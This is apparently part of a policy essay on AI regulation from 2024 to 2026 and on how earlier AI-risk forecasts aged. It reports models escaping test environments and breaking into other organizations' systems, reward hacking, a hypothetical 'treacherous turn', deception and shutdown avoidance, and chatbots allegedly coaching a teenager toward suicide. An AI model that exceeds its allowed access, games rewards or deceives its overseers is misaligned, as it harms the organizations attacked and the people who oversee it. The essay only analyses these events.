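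SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations as SB 1047, so within a year Newsom had accepted the focus on frontier models that he had criticized. Its obligations are much lighter than SB 1047's. At the second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others had already promised to write safety frameworks like those SB 53 requires, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it became law. Legislators passed the part of the safety community's program that the leading companies could accept. Even so, a company that breaks the law faces consequences it would not face for quietly dropping a voluntary promise.

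### Models that broke out of their tests

In 2026 governments faced a second perceived crisis, with better evidence than the first. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had also got into other organizations' systems. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Anthropic said the cause was not a deliberate escape but a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the models connected to the internet. Meta also reported an incident.

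These were present harms, since real companies had intruders in their systems. They were also close to the safety community's prediction that capable models would pursue a task in ways nobody intended.

Britain still had no AI law. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) reports that the government's legislative program in May did not include an AI bill. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, campaigners report that more than 100 British parliamentarians had publicly supported their statement on extinction risk by February 2026. In September, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a bill, drafted by the nonprofit ControlAI, to ban superintelligent AI. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar ban.

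This time, having a solution ready was not enough. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill had no government support, and bills from individual members rarely become law.

The government chose smaller measures that fitted its existing work on cybersecurity. On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to use frontier models to find weaknesses in government computers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Narayan also planned to amend a cybersecurity bill to deal with "loss-of-control" risks, a phrase from the AI safety literature. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, criticized the announcement for containing no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on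 AI developers.

Narayan reported that the AI Security Institute was testing American models again, after the Trump administration had blocked access for testers outside the United States. The block showed how much the institute depends on permission from others, even though it is well funded. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart.

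### Washington in 2026

The Trump administration had started to worry about frontier models before the July disclosures. In June the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine powerful models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the order as an apparent reaction to cybersecurity risks. The order ruled out mandatory licensing. But the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concluded that the United States now had licensing in practice.

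If so, an administration that disliked the phrase "AI safety" went further than Biden did, citing national security.

Pressure also came from inside the companies. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, more than 1,100 of their employees asked the government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The letter did not demand an immediate halt, as the 2023 pause letter had. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September.

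On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business. They agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and stop models from getting into computer systems they shouldn't enter.
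2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement.

The accord creates no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Several executives who came to the White House, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

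On December 3, officials and the six companies agreed on deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and announce how it will put the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for them, and its board committee should aim to have met to review compliance. It is too early to know whether the companies will meet these deadlines, or what would happen if one did not.

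The accord's name uses "super intelligence", a term Bostrom had made famous as the name of a danger. Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because the White House thought the term captured the technology's promise. The administration adopted the term without Bostrom's warning, although the accord itself asks companies to monitor alignment.

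In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei went further and proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block dangerous training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

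Critics on the left had made much the same charge about Bletchley, though they agree on little else with the people making it now. The charge has some force, because a large company can afford audits that might ruin a small competitor. But Amodei's plan is for frontier laboratories, and few small companies train frontier models. It would also be strange for Anthropic to support a power to block training if it cared only about profit, especially after the government had forced it to withdraw two models. Critics have usually accused the industry of wanting something closer to self-policing under the accord.

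### Did the AI safety movement fail?

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis at William & Mary, Kalish (2025) studied the movement in the United States and China from 2015 to 2024. Kalish concluded that the movement had many features of an epistemic community but failed to gain lasting influence in either country, because governments pushed its concerns aside when they conflicted with great-power competition.

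Kalish's conclusion still looks right for American federal law. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and by early December 2026 its only binding replacement on frontier safety was the occasional use of powers Congress had created for other purposes. Outside federal law, the conclusion was premature. California and New York passed their laws after Kalish's study ended, and Britain, which the study did not cover, has kept its institute through two changes of prime minister.

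Competition with China weakened American AI rules in 2025, but in 2026 national security concerns led the government to want to see models before their release. Security officials listen to warnings about AI when the danger resembles something they already fear, such as hacking or biological weapons. They have shown less interest in warnings that AI might slowly take over people's role in the economy.

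Progress in AI alone doesn't explain these changes. Models were far better in 2025 than in 2023, yet both governments became less worried, at least in public. They paid attention again after demonstrations that models could break into computer systems. Public demonstrations seem to influence governments more than steady improvement does. This is a problem for anticipatory work because the demonstration may be the first instance of the harm.

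Company interests are the hardest influence to separate from ideas, since several executives seem to believe the warnings. The measures governments adopted give some indication of how much those interests mattered. Leading companies had agreed beforehand to joint testing, published safety frameworks and the accord's audits. SB 1047 lacked their consent and failed. The main exception is the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, when the government used an export law to act against a company's interests.

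## How evidence of present harm becomes law

Warnings about catastrophic risk mostly reached governments through advisers, executives and officials who already took them seriously. Campaigns for laws against present harms are usually more public. Researchers measure the harm or a victim comes forward, journalists and lawyers publicize it, a legislator sponsors a bill, and the legislature passes a narrow rule that an agency must then enforce.

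Campaigns often do without one of these stages. Opponents of police face recognition had measurements before they had well-known victims. New York City's law on hiring software had research behind it but almost no identifiable victims. The laws on companion chatbots relied on victims' cases, with very little measurement.

### From "Gender Shades" to city bans

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify people as male or female from a photograph. About 80% of the people in one standard test collection and 86% in another had lighter skin, so a program could score well overall while often misclassifying people with darker skin. The study used a more balanced collection, built from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates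 of up to 34.7%, while the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%.

The three companies responded quickly, and by the time Buolamwini and Deborah Raji published a second test in 2019, they had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law regulated it, and Amazon paused police use of its program for a year, then extended the pause indefinitely.

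*Gender Shades* did not test the software police mostly use, which matches a face against a database. It cited earlier research showing that such software was less accurate for women, Black people and young adults, but the distinction was soon lost. The Center Square's *Minneapolis City Council votes to ban facial recognition for police use*, for example, attributed the MIT researchers' error rates to a "facial recognition study".

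San Francisco banned face recognition by its police and other city departments in 2019. The vote was eight to one, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*, and the ban exempted the airport and the port and did not apply to businesses. The ban was partly anticipatory, because the first widely known wrongful arrests involving face recognition, in Detroit, came to light only in 2020.

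Those arrests strengthened later campaigns. When Madison, Wisconsin, voted 17–2 for a ban in December 2020, supporters cited research on accuracy, and many speakers said they felt unsafe because of the color of their skin. *Madison City Council bans use of face surveillance technology* also reports the police's counterargument that the technology had helped them remove 12 children from trafficking that year. The council made an exception for such cases. Minneapolis followed with a unanimous vote in February 2021, and also barred its departments from using face-recognition results from anyone else.

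The campaign then stalled. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021, but no new ones in 2022 or 2023. New Orleans overturned its ban in July 2022, the same month Virginia ended a year-old prohibition on local police use. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) linked the retreat to rising crime and more lobbying by developers. San Francisco still has its ban, but a 2024 ballot measure expanded police surveillance powers. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026), a strongly critical article in a local publication, argues that the ban is ineffective.

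Police can also get around limits by having someone else run the search. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected when New Orleans officers relied on a private camera network to do what the city's rules did not allow. Milwaukee's police were sending photographs to other agencies before the end of 2022 but did not reveal it until April 2025. Such delays in disclosure would make it hard to measure what any ban has achieved.

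Public pressure still changes police policy in some places. Jannene (2026), in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, reports that Milwaukee residents testified for more than three hours in February 2026. A member of the city's police oversight commission cited wrongful-arrest settlements elsewhere, including $300,000 in Detroit, as a risk to taxpayers. The next day the police department announced a moratorium on facial recognition. The moratorium is voluntary, so the department could end it.

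### New York City's bias audits

People who are denied a job because of biased software have more trouble proving it than people who are wrongly arrested. A rejected applicant may never learn that a program was involved, let alone how it treated others. New York City tried to solve this problem with Local Law 144, which made employers publish measurements from bias audits. The law passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), no other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

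The New York law requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for differences in results by sex and race. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that employers don't have to act on a bad result.

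The law also covers fewer tools than it might seem to. It applies only if an employer relies entirely on a program's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human, and employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that industry lobbying influenced these criteria and helped keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the audits.

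For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law or decided that it didn't apply to them.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits from the law's first 16 months. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although, according to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, often with some automated screening. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8.

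Missing data makes even the reassuring results hard to trust, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the employer in the earlier example also had 50 applicants whose sex it didn't know. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.53. If all 50 were women and all advanced, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

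Auditors also have a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave them to work out how to get access to a program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law lets them use test data if there are too few real applicants, and some tested programs with randomly generated scores.

Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 report in which the New York State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. When they called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the right agency.

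The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has a more aggressive commissioner and a bigger budget. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The agency's largest settlement so far, for $131.5 million, was with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay.

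No one knows whether the law has made hiring fairer. It would be some evidence if disparities fell from one year's audits to the next, but Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and they often couldn't tell whether the software had changed in between.

Illinois has gone further than New York City. Since January 2026, it has required employers to disclose their use of AI and has prohibited discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The federal government has moved the other way. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, the kind of discrimination these audits measure, in which a practice harms one group more than another even if nobody intended it.

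### Lawsuits over companion chatbots

The laws on companion chatbots began with the deaths of children. The mother of a Florida boy who died by suicide sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. In 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his death. The Independent's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reports that concern grew after these and similar cases. It also cites an advocacy group's estimate that technology companies spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against California's AI bills.

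In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed one of those bills, SB 243, which State Senator Steve Padilla had sponsored. Jones Walker's *California's SB 243 Mandates Companion AI Safety And Accountability* (2025) sets out its main requirements. Companies must remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine, refer users who mention suicide to crisis services, and take reasonable steps to keep sexual content from children. People who are injured by a company's violation can sue. OpenAI and Meta had already announced changes to how their chatbots respond to distressed teenagers, so the lawsuits and publicity probably affected the products before the law did.

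Other states soon did the same. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about at least six deaths in which chatbots had allegedly played a part, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. By mid-2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed laws in 15 states, with sponsors from both parties. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that companion chatbot laws had much in common, including reminders and plans for responding to talk of suicide.

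Some bereaved parents thought this was too little. Lori and Avery Schott, whose 18-year-old daughter had died by suicide, told Colorado lawmakers that a similar bill would give parents a "false sense of safety" and shield companies from liability. Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that they also complained that the industry had been heard while grieving families were excluded.

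California replaced its rules on children within a year. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which includes "Adam's Law". National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that companies will have to assess the risks to children before they release a new companion chatbot, and later pay for independent audits. By default, children will be able to use one for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Although the law came out of present-focused work, the assessment it requires before release is an anticipatory rule.

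New York's second law on the subject, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, prohibits 12 kinds of chatbot behavior with children, including claiming to have emotions, flattering the child and encouraging secrecy. El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $25,000 per violation from January 2027. In the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum questions where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behavior begins. The worry is fair because the law doesn't define flattery.

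Nobody knows yet whether any of these laws protect children. The first annual reports under SB 243 are due in July 2027, and they will include how often companies referred users to crisis services, not how many children came to harm. The size of the problem is also uncertain. In one survey, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion, and a few deaths among so many users, though terrible, don't show whether chatbots make suicide more common. Reminders and crisis referrals are easy enough to provide that this evidence justifies them, but strict time limits need stronger evidence because some children may find the conversations helpful.

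In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, combining complaints about present harm with warnings about future AI. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states' demands include a limit on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that Idaho's complaint alleges a plausible threat of "civilizational collapse". The states have not yet proved their allegations in court. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

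Hochul signed New York's law six days before the US midterm elections, while running for reelection. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on children's use of chatbots, job losses, and electricity bills blamed on data centers. Jobs and children had also moved Americans most in Trippenbach and colleagues' survey a year earlier. But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

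### One product at a time

Laws that start from a particular harm tend to cover a particular product. California's definition of a companion chatbot, for example, leaves out certain chatbots in video games, although a child could presumably become attached to one of those too. When police adopt a different surveillance tool, opponents have to start again. San Diego's council voted unanimously in November 2026 to stop using cameras that read license plates, after an attempt to ban them failed in June. KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* attributes the change partly to lawsuits by people who said the cameras had misidentified them. Two said police had wrongly arrested them, and another said police had shot him.

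This route is also slow for the people it is meant to protect. Most of Adam's Law will take effect in July 2027, about two years after Adam Raine's death, and companies have until 2029 to complete their first audits. That is quick for legislation, but many children will use the chatbots in the meantime.

Narrow laws have advantages. Legislators can understand them, people can see whether a company has obeyed a simple rule such as the three-hour reminder, and a state can replace a weak version, as California did. A broader law may take much longer to pass, though the EU's AI Act covers hiring software among several high-risk uses. Older general laws can fill some of the gaps. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) notes that federal employment discrimination law already applies to automated decisions, and the eight states did not need a new AI law to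 sue OpenAI. Both examples support Dickinson's argument for relying on old, general rules. But someone must still enforce those rules, and the federal government's retreat from disparate impact leaves more of that work to states and private lawsuits.

Weak enforcement is probably the most serious problem. An employer that expects the city never to check has little reason to pay for an honest audit. Letting injured people sue, as California does with chatbots, makes enforcement less dependent on one agency. This would help less in hiring, where applicants rarely know they have a case.

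### Did early warnings limit discrimination?

Lazar credits researchers' early warnings with keeping the harm from algorithmic discrimination below what people had feared. If that is right, it is one of the best examples of anticipatory work succeeding.

The second test of facial analysis programs supports part of the argument. Raji and Buolamwini included programs from two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's about 23%, while the worst program from the three companies named in 2018 had improved to 17%. The comparison is small, and the companies may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that public criticism made the named companies improve faster. It doesn't show that fewer people suffered. A program that is better at telling men from women does not necessarily lead to fewer wrongful arrests, and police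 might use face recognition more often if they think it has become accurate.

The claim that the total harm was modest is harder to support. Researchers did not agree in advance on how much discrimination to expect, so whether the harm was "less than feared" depends on whose expectations it is compared with. The harm might also look small because organizations were slow to adopt the software or because nobody measured it properly, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

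| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Early warnings worked | Programs that researchers criticized improved sooner than similar ones they had not examined | Repeated tests of both groups, and company records of why they changed or canceled products |
| Adoption was slow | Programs often treated people unfairly but made few decisions | Yearly counts of the people whom programs ranked, rejected or identified |
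| People failed to measure the harm | Known harm rises sharply when someone looks carefully | Complete data on applicants, matched applications that differ only in race or sex, and public records of police searches |

The number of victims alone can't show whether slow adoption or better software limited the harm. A thousand unfair rejections could mean that programs mistreated 10% of 10,000 applicants or 1% of 100,000. If the rate was 10%, slow adoption kept the total down. A rate of 1% would suggest that the software was better than people feared, though researchers would still have to show that their warnings were the reason.

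In hiring, poor measurement is a serious possibility. Most of the New York audits lacked data on some applicants, and the Comptroller's staff found many more possible violations than the city had. These were mostly failures to meet audit rules, so they show that the city would have had trouble noticing discrimination, but they don't prove that the programs discriminated. Slow adoption is a less convincing explanation for large companies. Nearly all of them use software to manage applications, although it is unclear how many let a program reject people.

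Lazar's claim is therefore plausible for the accuracy of facial analysis but largely untested for hiring. New York could produce some of the missing evidence by requiring employers to submit every audit to a public archive that keeps old versions available, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. Researchers could then see whether the disparities shrink, although they would still need better data on applicants to trust the result.

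## How ethical foresight falls behind the technology

Some other warnings from before ChatGPT are easier to check than those about discrimination, because they were specific enough to compare with what had happened by late 2026. Foresight of this kind can fail in four ways:

- Unforeseen development: something important happened that the authors had not considered.
- Missed forecast: a harm they predicted did not arrive, or was much smaller than they expected.
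- Wrong mechanism: the problem was real, but they were mistaken about what would cause it.
- Ignored warning: they were right, but the people who could have acted did not.

When people ignore a warning, the failure is theirs. A forecast of harm that doesn't come true may not be a failure, because people can prevent the harm by heeding the warning.

### *Superintelligence* and the arrival of language models

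Bostrom's 2014 book brought the alignment problem to a wide audience. Quanta Magazine illustrates the problem with a robot vacuum cleaner. A programmer wanted it to stop bumping into furniture, so he connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalized collisions with the front bumper. The vacuum began driving backward instead. Bostrom worried about what would happen if someone made the same kind of mistake with a superintelligent machine.

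Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) does not describe the kind of AI that most people now use. As Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) points out, the key paper behind ChatGPT's architecture appeared three years later, in 2017. Bostrom thought that anyone who built a machine that understood language as well as an adult would probably have solved everything else too, or be "a very short step" from doing so. *Book Review* (2026), a blog post, objects that computers can now interpret most ordinary language, but that this has led neither to general intelligence nor to faster science. The point about science is out of date, since AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But Bostrom does seem to have been wrong to expect the other abilities to arrive with language. Chatbots handled everyday language well by 2023, and for several years since, people have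 used AI that is brilliant at some tasks and unreliable at others.

Some critics say Bostrom assumed that programmers would write human values into a machine by hand and get them wrong. That criticism is only partly fair, because he also discussed machines that learn values. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that GPT-4 generally does what people intend and not just what they literally say. If so, the failure would not come from a badly written instruction. But the underlying problem remains in another form, because developers now train models with rewards, and a model can learn to earn a reward without doing the job. This probably explains some of the "cheating" that Britain's AI Security Institute studies.

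Bostrom's claim about a "treacherous turn" remains untested. In this scenario, an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. The models that got into other companies' systems in 2026 did not follow this pattern, since their developers found out and published the details. But good behavior by current models is not evidence against the claim either, because Bostrom expected such an AI to behave well until it was too late to stop it.

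Language models also surprised people writing much closer to their arrival. The engineer Eric Drexler published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a long report on the prospects for advanced AI, in 2019, one month before OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that the report's abstract account of how people would develop AI still fitted, but that the technology had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". His admission is more convincing than his praise because he was assessing his own report.

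### What the 2018 report on malicious use expected

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to harm people. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the 26 authors. They considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, a period that ended about three months after ChatGPT's release. They knew of no documented attack that had used AI, although 62% of those surveyed at a computer security conference expected one within a year. They offered their scenarios as illustrations rather than definite forecasts, so the table compares possibilities with outcomes.

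| What the authors thought might happen | The situation by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software writes personal scam messages in bulk, even in languages the criminal does not speak | Language models can do this cheaply, though it is unclear how much crime they have added |
| Software imitates a particular person's voice | Voice-cloning programs are widely available |
| Attackers automate the search for software flaws | Models find such flaws, and some got into real companies' systems during their developers' tests |
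| Terrorists use commercial drones and robots as weapons | Drones became central to the war in Ukraine, but mostly in the hands of armies and with human pilots |
| Fake videos and personalized propaganda damage public debate | Convincing fake videos are easy to make, but did not overwhelm the 2024 elections |

Brundage and colleagues predicted well which abilities to worry about, but were less accurate about where those abilities would come from. For hacking, they expected neural networks to improve "fuzzing", in which a tester feeds a program huge numbers of inputs until one exposes a flaw. They also expected attackers to build specialized programs that learned by trial and error. The models that got into companies' systems in 2026 were general-purpose, the same kind that people use to draft emails.

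Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers in sensitive areas should assess the risks of a result before publishing it. Such an assessment might identify the danger in a paper about a new hacking tool. It would be less effective for a general-purpose model, which acquires hacking skill along with its other abilities from research that looks harmless.

They also asked whether companies could limit misuse by letting customers use an AI system through a central service without access to its technical details. This suggestion has lasted better, since the leading companies now sell their best models this way, though no doubt mainly for commercial reasons.

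The paper leaves out harms that involve no attacker, such as bias, unemployment and unsafe competition between developers. That was a reasonable way to limit the subject, but it also means that nobody could have used the paper's framework to anticipate the trouble with companion chatbots, where a company can hurt a child without intending to.

### GPT-2 and the flood of fakes

GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT, could write coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions, because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse. It released the others in May, August and November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped this staged release would buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

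*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes what OpenAI learned in those nine months. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, a few explicit plans and no clear cases of people sharing malicious code. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and their interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that news coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion, so the warning may have briefly drawn attention to the danger.

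The forecast that GPT-2 would cause a flood of fake text was wrong. OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model may have helped, but there are simpler explanations. People still found it difficult to get convincing messages out of the model without checking each one. Students had also copied GPT-2, and one group published its version, so OpenAI could not have held the technology back for long. OpenAI also admitted that it could not see much of what governments and sophisticated criminals were doing.

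Delaying GPT-2's release gained little time. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Stability AI tried a similar approach with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the model itself 12 days after the company first let people use it online.

Solaiman and colleagues predicted the next stage better. They expected somebody to offer a simple public service for generating text, which would let people without technical skill misuse the technology. They also mentioned that schools might need to detect AI writing. Three years later, OpenAI itself released ChatGPT, the best-known service of this kind.

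As models improved, the fear of a flood of synthetic content returned, and before the 2024 elections some people predicted that synthetic text, images and video would overwhelm voters. In the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar says it was premature to expect such content to destroy democratic institutions on its own, citing a 2023 article by Sarah Kreps and a colleague. Kreps had also worked on the GPT-2 report. Lazar recommends a 2024 article by Felix Simon and colleagues as a more sober assessment; its title calls AI's impact on elections overblown.

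The GPT-2 report already contained part of the explanation. Online platforms look for abuse partly by checking who is posting, how fast and from where, so a better source of fake text is not enough for a successful campaign. A propagandist also has to reach people and change their minds. Lazar mentions a similar mistake about narrowly targeted advertisements, whose effects turned out to be modest at most.

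One year of elections does not show that synthetic media are harmless. Brundage and colleagues had also worried that convincing fakes would make it easier for people to deny genuine evidence against them. That damage could build up slowly, and counting fake videos during a campaign would not reveal it.

### What became of "Stochastic Parrots"

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether language models could be too big. It described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that joins pieces of language according to probability, without reference to meaning. It warned that internet text overrepresents some groups' views, that nobody could properly document such large collections, and that training used a lot of energy. It urged researchers to look for alternatives to ever larger models.

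Gebru lost her job at Google in the dispute over this paper. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* reports that the company fired her nine days before the conference accepted the paper, after she refused to remove her name from it. Google said she had resigned. The industry went on to build much larger models despite the paper's warnings, though some parts of the paper have held up much better than others.

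The claim about understanding has held up the worst. Bender and colleagues cited experiments in which removing accidental clues from language tests showed that models had been relying on them. They also argued that a system trained only on text has no access to what the text is about. Both points concerned the models of the time. Developers have since trained models on images and sound too, and rewarded them for correct answers. People can still debate whether a model that proves a theorem understands it, but anyone who used the parrot argument to predict what models would never do was badly wrong.

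The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, argues that critics weakened their sound demands for transparency and responsibility by also claiming that the technology did not work very well. When GPT-4 plainly did work, people found it easy to dismiss everything else the critics had said. This is one commentator's impression of online arguments, and it is more a criticism of how others used the phrase than of the paper.

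Bender and colleagues were also wrong to doubt that large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changing language and attitudes. Companies now replace their models frequently, and many chatbots can look up recent web pages.

Their warning about energy is a better example of a real problem that took a different form. They emphasized carbon emissions and cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person emits about 5 tonnes a year. By 2026, American politicians were campaigning on household electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers.

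People naturally assume that fluent language comes from someone who means it and can answer for it. In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", Bender and colleagues therefore warned that systems designed to mimic humans convincingly "bring risk of extreme harms", whether or not the systems understand anything. Companies released companion chatbots anyway, and American states began to regulate them only after children had died. This is the clearest ignored warning in any of these works, although the paper gave different examples. It described extremists using fake supporters to attract recruits, and a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

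### Why the research ages

All of these works relied on assumptions about how people would build AI, some of which proved wrong. Ordinary academic delays make this worse. The malicious-use report came out a year after the workshop that led to it. Bareis and colleagues' review and the London survey of AI researchers both appeared in 2026 with material from 2024. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time.

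Researchers may also lose access to a model after studying it. Anyone can still download GPT-2 and repeat the 2019 experiments. But OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own service and has since withdrawn the original version, so outsiders can no longer check the early findings about how GPT-3 might help extremists. They also can't tell whether a newer model has the same fault because of its design or a different fault that looks similar.

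The subjects ethicists study have changed too. Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, reviewed 179 documents from 2021 onward and found 378 ethical issues in 19 areas. Earlier reviews had not emphasized some of these subjects, including hallucination (a model's false but confident statements), jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), copyright, and effects on human creativity. Fairness and safety had become more prominent, and accountability and trustworthiness less so. Some of this change may come from the sources, because the earlier reviews covered ethics guidelines and Hagendorff covered research papers.

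Hagendorff also found that papers often repeated one another's claims without new evidence. Many stated that language models could help people create dangerous pathogens. Hagendorff traced this claim to a handful of experiments, which could not show that the models were more useful for this than a search engine. Such repetition keeps an old finding in circulation after the models have changed, whether the finding was too alarming or too reassuring.

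Some of Hagendorff's own judgments have held up better than others. The complaint that researchers rarely discussed AI agents was perceptive. But Hagendorff also listed cyberattacks among the risks with little or no evidence, and called AI that deceives its developers or avoids being shut down a "fictitious" threat. Two years later, models had gained access to real companies' systems. The remark about cyberattacks may have been accurate in 2024, since it described the evidence at the time. Calling a threat fictitious was a much riskier claim because it was a prediction.

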